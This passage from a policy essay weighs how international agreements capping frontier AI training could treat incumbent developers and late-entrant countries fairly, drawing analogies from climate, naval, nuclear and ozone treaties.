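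Knight rejects the argument from property and proposes one based on welfare. Suppose two equally well-off people emit six and three tonnes of carbon a year and must cut their combined emissions to five tonnes. If each already has an allowance of two tonnes, the fifth tonne should probably go to the heavier emitter, who would otherwise have to cut by two-thirds, compared with one-third for the other. Knight calls his position moderate, because past emissions are only one consideration. Basic needs take priority, and being rich weakens a country's claim.

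The argument fits AI fairly well. A hospital or software company that has organised its work around a model would lose more if the model disappeared than one that had never used it. This is a reason to keep the model running for its users, many of whom live outside the country that trained it, but it does not give the company that owns the model a right to decide who uses it.

### What late entrants lose

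Bovens thinks it would border on "moral madness" to fix the ratio of emissions per person in India and the United States forever at an early level such as 1:100. Someone who cannot get a boat licence can find another lake or hobby, but a country that cannot industrialise stays poor. He therefore wants emission rights to start unequal and steadily converge.

A late entrant in AI could be in either position. If it can use the leaders' models cheaply and train smaller ones for its own needs, it has lost relatively little. If the leaders can cut off access, and AI becomes as important as its developers expect, the comparison with industry is closer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models. The models were available again within weeks, but a government deciding whether to rely on American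 AI would take the order into account.

Critics also say that grandfathering rewards those who raced. Knight, writing about climate, replies that it can be reasonable to let people continue something they should not have started, if stopping abruptly would hurt them badly. This argument works for people surprised by a new rule. But AI companies would see a treaty coming and could train larger models while governments negotiated. An earlier baseline, such as the day talks opened, would remove that incentive, but companies would then have to shut down models that people had begun to rely on during the talks.

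Another complaint is that late entrants have to give up the largest models because of a danger they did not create. Bovens accepts a version of this complaint and thinks rich countries owe poorer ones financial help for having kept emitting after the atmosphere had run out of room. By the same reasoning, the leading AI companies should pay for inspections and perhaps for other countries' access. Knight goes further and objects that people born after the resource has run out never had a chance to claim a share. A country that first acquires the engineers and power stations for large models in 2035 could raise the same objection to a 2027 deadline.

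The exemption would also protect a handful of firms from competition. Climate policy offers other ways to distribute allowances. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which proposes tradable allowances for AI, compares allocating them by past use with allocating them by a benchmark. It finds that allocation by past use curbs emissions but does less to encourage efficient technology. Allowances could work for a cap on a country's total chips, but they would work poorly for a cap on single training runs, because a run above the cap is just as dangerous if the developer has bought allowances for it.

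### Chinese objections

The Chinese government declared in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. Chinese critics regard American proposals for a pause as a threat to that right. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic proposed a pause three days after filing to sell shares to the public. It cites analysts who thought a pause would raise barriers to new entrants and extend the company's lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly accused Anthropic of wanting the government to protect it from cheaper open models.

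Before talks planned for September 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV set out two conditions in a post, according to the Center for American Progress. The United States and China would have to separate a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and the United States would have to show that any rules bound its own companies equally. The Center argues that the United States has largely met the second, because it has restricted the release of several American models but no Chinese ones.

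Rules that apply equally can still preserve a lead. If inspectors audited American and Chinese companies in the same way, the American companies would still own the larger exempt models. The CCTV conditions are therefore easier to satisfy than the complaint from Fudan.

Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading Chinese military thinkers regard arms control in general as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. He says they also think concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Xi Jinping has nonetheless said that AI must always remain under human control, and Beijing has its own reasons to fear an American model that escapes human control.

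### American objections and the value of a lead

Some American opponents of AI limits worry about the reverse, that a limit would let China catch up. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written before the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a warning. Japan left the treaty and built freely, while the other parties had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. R Street therefore favours talking to China but not signing an agreement.

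The history is less damning than this suggests. The limits bound Japan until the end of 1936, and the United States had left much of its allowance unused, except in battleships. R Street has a better example in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed but violated by secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Secret research is a problem for AI agreements too, but R Street overstates it by saying that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since most proposals count computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers favour this measure because large amounts of computing hardware are easy to detect and come from few suppliers.

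The same treaty can justify both the American and the Chinese fears. A fixed cap would let Chinese developers train new models as large as any new American ones, but they still could not match the older American models.

McGuire wants a deal eventually but thinks the United States should first widen its lead. He put the lead at eight months and thought tighter export controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. In his view, China would then have reason to accept limits because it would want some restraint on American AI, and it would comply for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also wants to extend the lead, but mainly to gain time to manage the risks, according to Import AI (2026).

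Earlier negotiations give McGuire some support. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of 60 per cent of American capital-ship tonnage, partly because it expected to lose a building race. But the Soviet Union negotiated seriously over long-range missiles only once it had caught up, and China has so far responded to American nuclear superiority by building more warheads. A country may accept a limit because it is losing a race, unless it thinks the limit will keep it behind permanently.

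Washington can also use the lead as leverage only if it is willing to give up part of it. That would be harder to justify at home with a two-year lead than with an eight-month one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has ruled out stopping first: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### What the companies propose

The leading companies have made much the same argument about one another. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Fortune reported that Anthropic wanted a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped "under the same conditions". Fortune also reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Anthropic's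 chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September OpenAI promised to work for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

The insistence on acting together is understandable because, as Lawfare explains, each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should keep going. A 2023 open letter asked all of them to pause for six months, and none did.

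But if every company stops at once under the same conditions, the freeze preserves their current order. The date would matter, as it did for the *Mutsu*. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after it published its proposal. A rule exempting models already released would have covered them if it took effect on 10 June but not on 4 June.

### Sharing access and benefits

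The leaders could compensate late entrants by sharing what AI produces. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made a similar bargain. It recognised five nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967, and promised the other members access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. The treaty has about 190 members, so most governments evidently found the terms tolerable. India, which has long called the treaty discriminatory, never joined and later tested weapons of its own.

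For a country that mainly wants better medicine or software, guaranteed access to a leading model would remove most of the disadvantage of not training one. Many governments outside the two leading countries seem to want practical benefits like these. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the United Nations on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

The promise is hard to make reliable. Anthropic itself chose the 150 or so organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that got access to a model it considered too dangerous to release. A binding treaty could take that choice away from the company and its government. Countries would be safer still with copies that ran in their own data centres, but each copy would give thieves another chance to steal the model. Access would also do little for China, which wants to avoid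 depending on American technology and already has capable models that anyone can download.

### Later deadlines for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. To qualify, a country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. It could increase its use during the delay, but not beyond that figure. In 1990 the parties added a fund, paid for by richer countries, to help with the cost of switching to substitutes. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years.

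The Montreal Protocol's ten-year grace period for developing countries answered the objection that late entrants were bearing the burden of other countries' pollution. It did relatively little harm to the ozone layer, because the damage depends on the total amount of chemicals and small users could add only a limited amount. The danger from AI might come from a single training run. Letting late entrants exceed the limit for ten years would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to prevent that run, whoever carried it out.

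A delay could still work for obligations where waiting is less dangerous. Countries with few chips might get extra time and outside money to register them or set up inspections, while the cap on training applied to everyone immediately. That would address small countries' complaints about cost, but not their complaint about being kept from the frontier.

Governments would also have to decide which countries counted as late entrants. China qualified as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, which gave such countries ten extra years to comply. It could seek similar treatment in an AI agreement based on its computing capacity per person. If it has a tenth of American capacity and four times as many people, it has about a fortieth as much per person. But few US senators would vote to give the second-largest AI power ten extra years for that reason.

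### Fixed terms and exit conditions

A late entrant might accept an inferior position for a few years if it could be sure of getting out of it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nine agreements and found that none specified when its purpose would be complete. They mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on computation. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

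The short term would address much of the Chinese suspicion, since no one could make a temporary disadvantage permanent without China's agreement. It would also partly answer Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, who asks in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* what would have to be true before a pause could end, and who would decide. Finke leaves the conditions for later but specifies who proposes them and who must agree.

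The plan would not satisfy R Street, which opposes binding limits of any length. Finke warns that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could use the time to prepare for the next race. The country with the most chips when the agreement ends would also start that race ahead, so a late entrant could be freed from the limits without improving its position.

Making an agreement's end depend on safety instead of a date creates a different problem. Finke warns that somebody might work to keep the agreement in force after it was safe to relax. The owners of the largest exempt models would have an obvious motive. If the condition were a period without AI-related accidents, an opponent of relaxing the limit could even cause an accident.

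The notice period also favours the leaders. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has been well behind but obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The late entrant's progress would be the emergency that lets members leave. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in as little as four months, and Finke wants members to have time to stay ahead.

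Ball also asks whether Washington would have to stop American investors and researchers from moving to countries that had not signed. Because they might move, any country able to host large data centres could demand something in return for joining. If all such countries joined, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

### Equal ceilings in stages

Bovens's preferred solution for emissions, unequal rights that converge, could also apply to computing capacity. Suppose the United States has 100 units and China has 10, both countries' chips are evenly spread in age, and each chip lasts five years. If a treaty lets each country install 11 new units a year, the American total falls by nine a year because 20 old units wear out, while China's rises by nine because only two do.

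| Years after the limit begins | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10:1 |
| 1 | 91 | 19 | 4.8:1 |
| 2 | 82 | 28 | 2.9:1 |
| 3 | 73 | 37 | 2:1 |
| 4 | 64 | 46 | 1.4:1 |
| 5 | 55 | 55 | 1:1 |

Equal limits on new chips would thus produce equal stocks in five years, without anyone switching off a working chip. The method respects past investment in the way Bovens wants, because owners get the full use of the chips they bought, but their purchases give them no claim to anything afterwards.

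An equal ceiling would answer the Chinese objection to a permanent lower rank better than any other remedy here. American opponents would object strongly. China cannot yet make enough advanced chips, so the United States would probably have to sell them to its rival while halving its own capacity. McGuire prefers almost exactly the opposite policy. Smaller countries would gain nothing unless they received allowances too.

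A longer schedule, or convergence to a ratio such as 2:1, would be easier for Washington to accept. But China would want to know what would stop a future American government from leaving in the third year, after benefiting from most of its lead and before giving up the rest.

### One laboratory above the limit

Several proposals prohibit national and private projects above a certain size but let a single international laboratory go further. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would do the same above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues include no such exemption in their 2025 draft, but they would make a jointly monitored project one of the conditions for ending the halt.

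No country or company could then race ahead, and every member could have a share in the most advanced work. This addresses the companies' fear that a rival will overtake them if they slow down. It could also address the Chinese objection, depending on how members divided control. If members had votes in proportion to the chips they contributed, the United States would have several times as many votes as China, and the laboratory would reproduce the existing ratio. If the two countries had equal votes and a veto each, they would have equal power, but more than everyone else.

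The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds if the limit marks the point at which nobody knows how to control a model, because an international staff would not know either. Supporters can reply that a laboratory without competitors could work slowly and stop when something went wrong. That is an advantage over the present race, but it reduces the danger only if the laboratory's members agree on when to stop.

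The laboratory would also hold, perhaps indefinitely, a right that no one else could acquire. Finke points out that the laboratory could become powerful compared with any single member. If the halt could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could prolong it by staying away.

Bilge's proposal limits this power by banning all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, including the joint laboratory's. That is a twentieth of the computation used for Grok 4. If the agreement exempted existing models, xAI could keep running a model far larger than any the joint laboratory could legally build.
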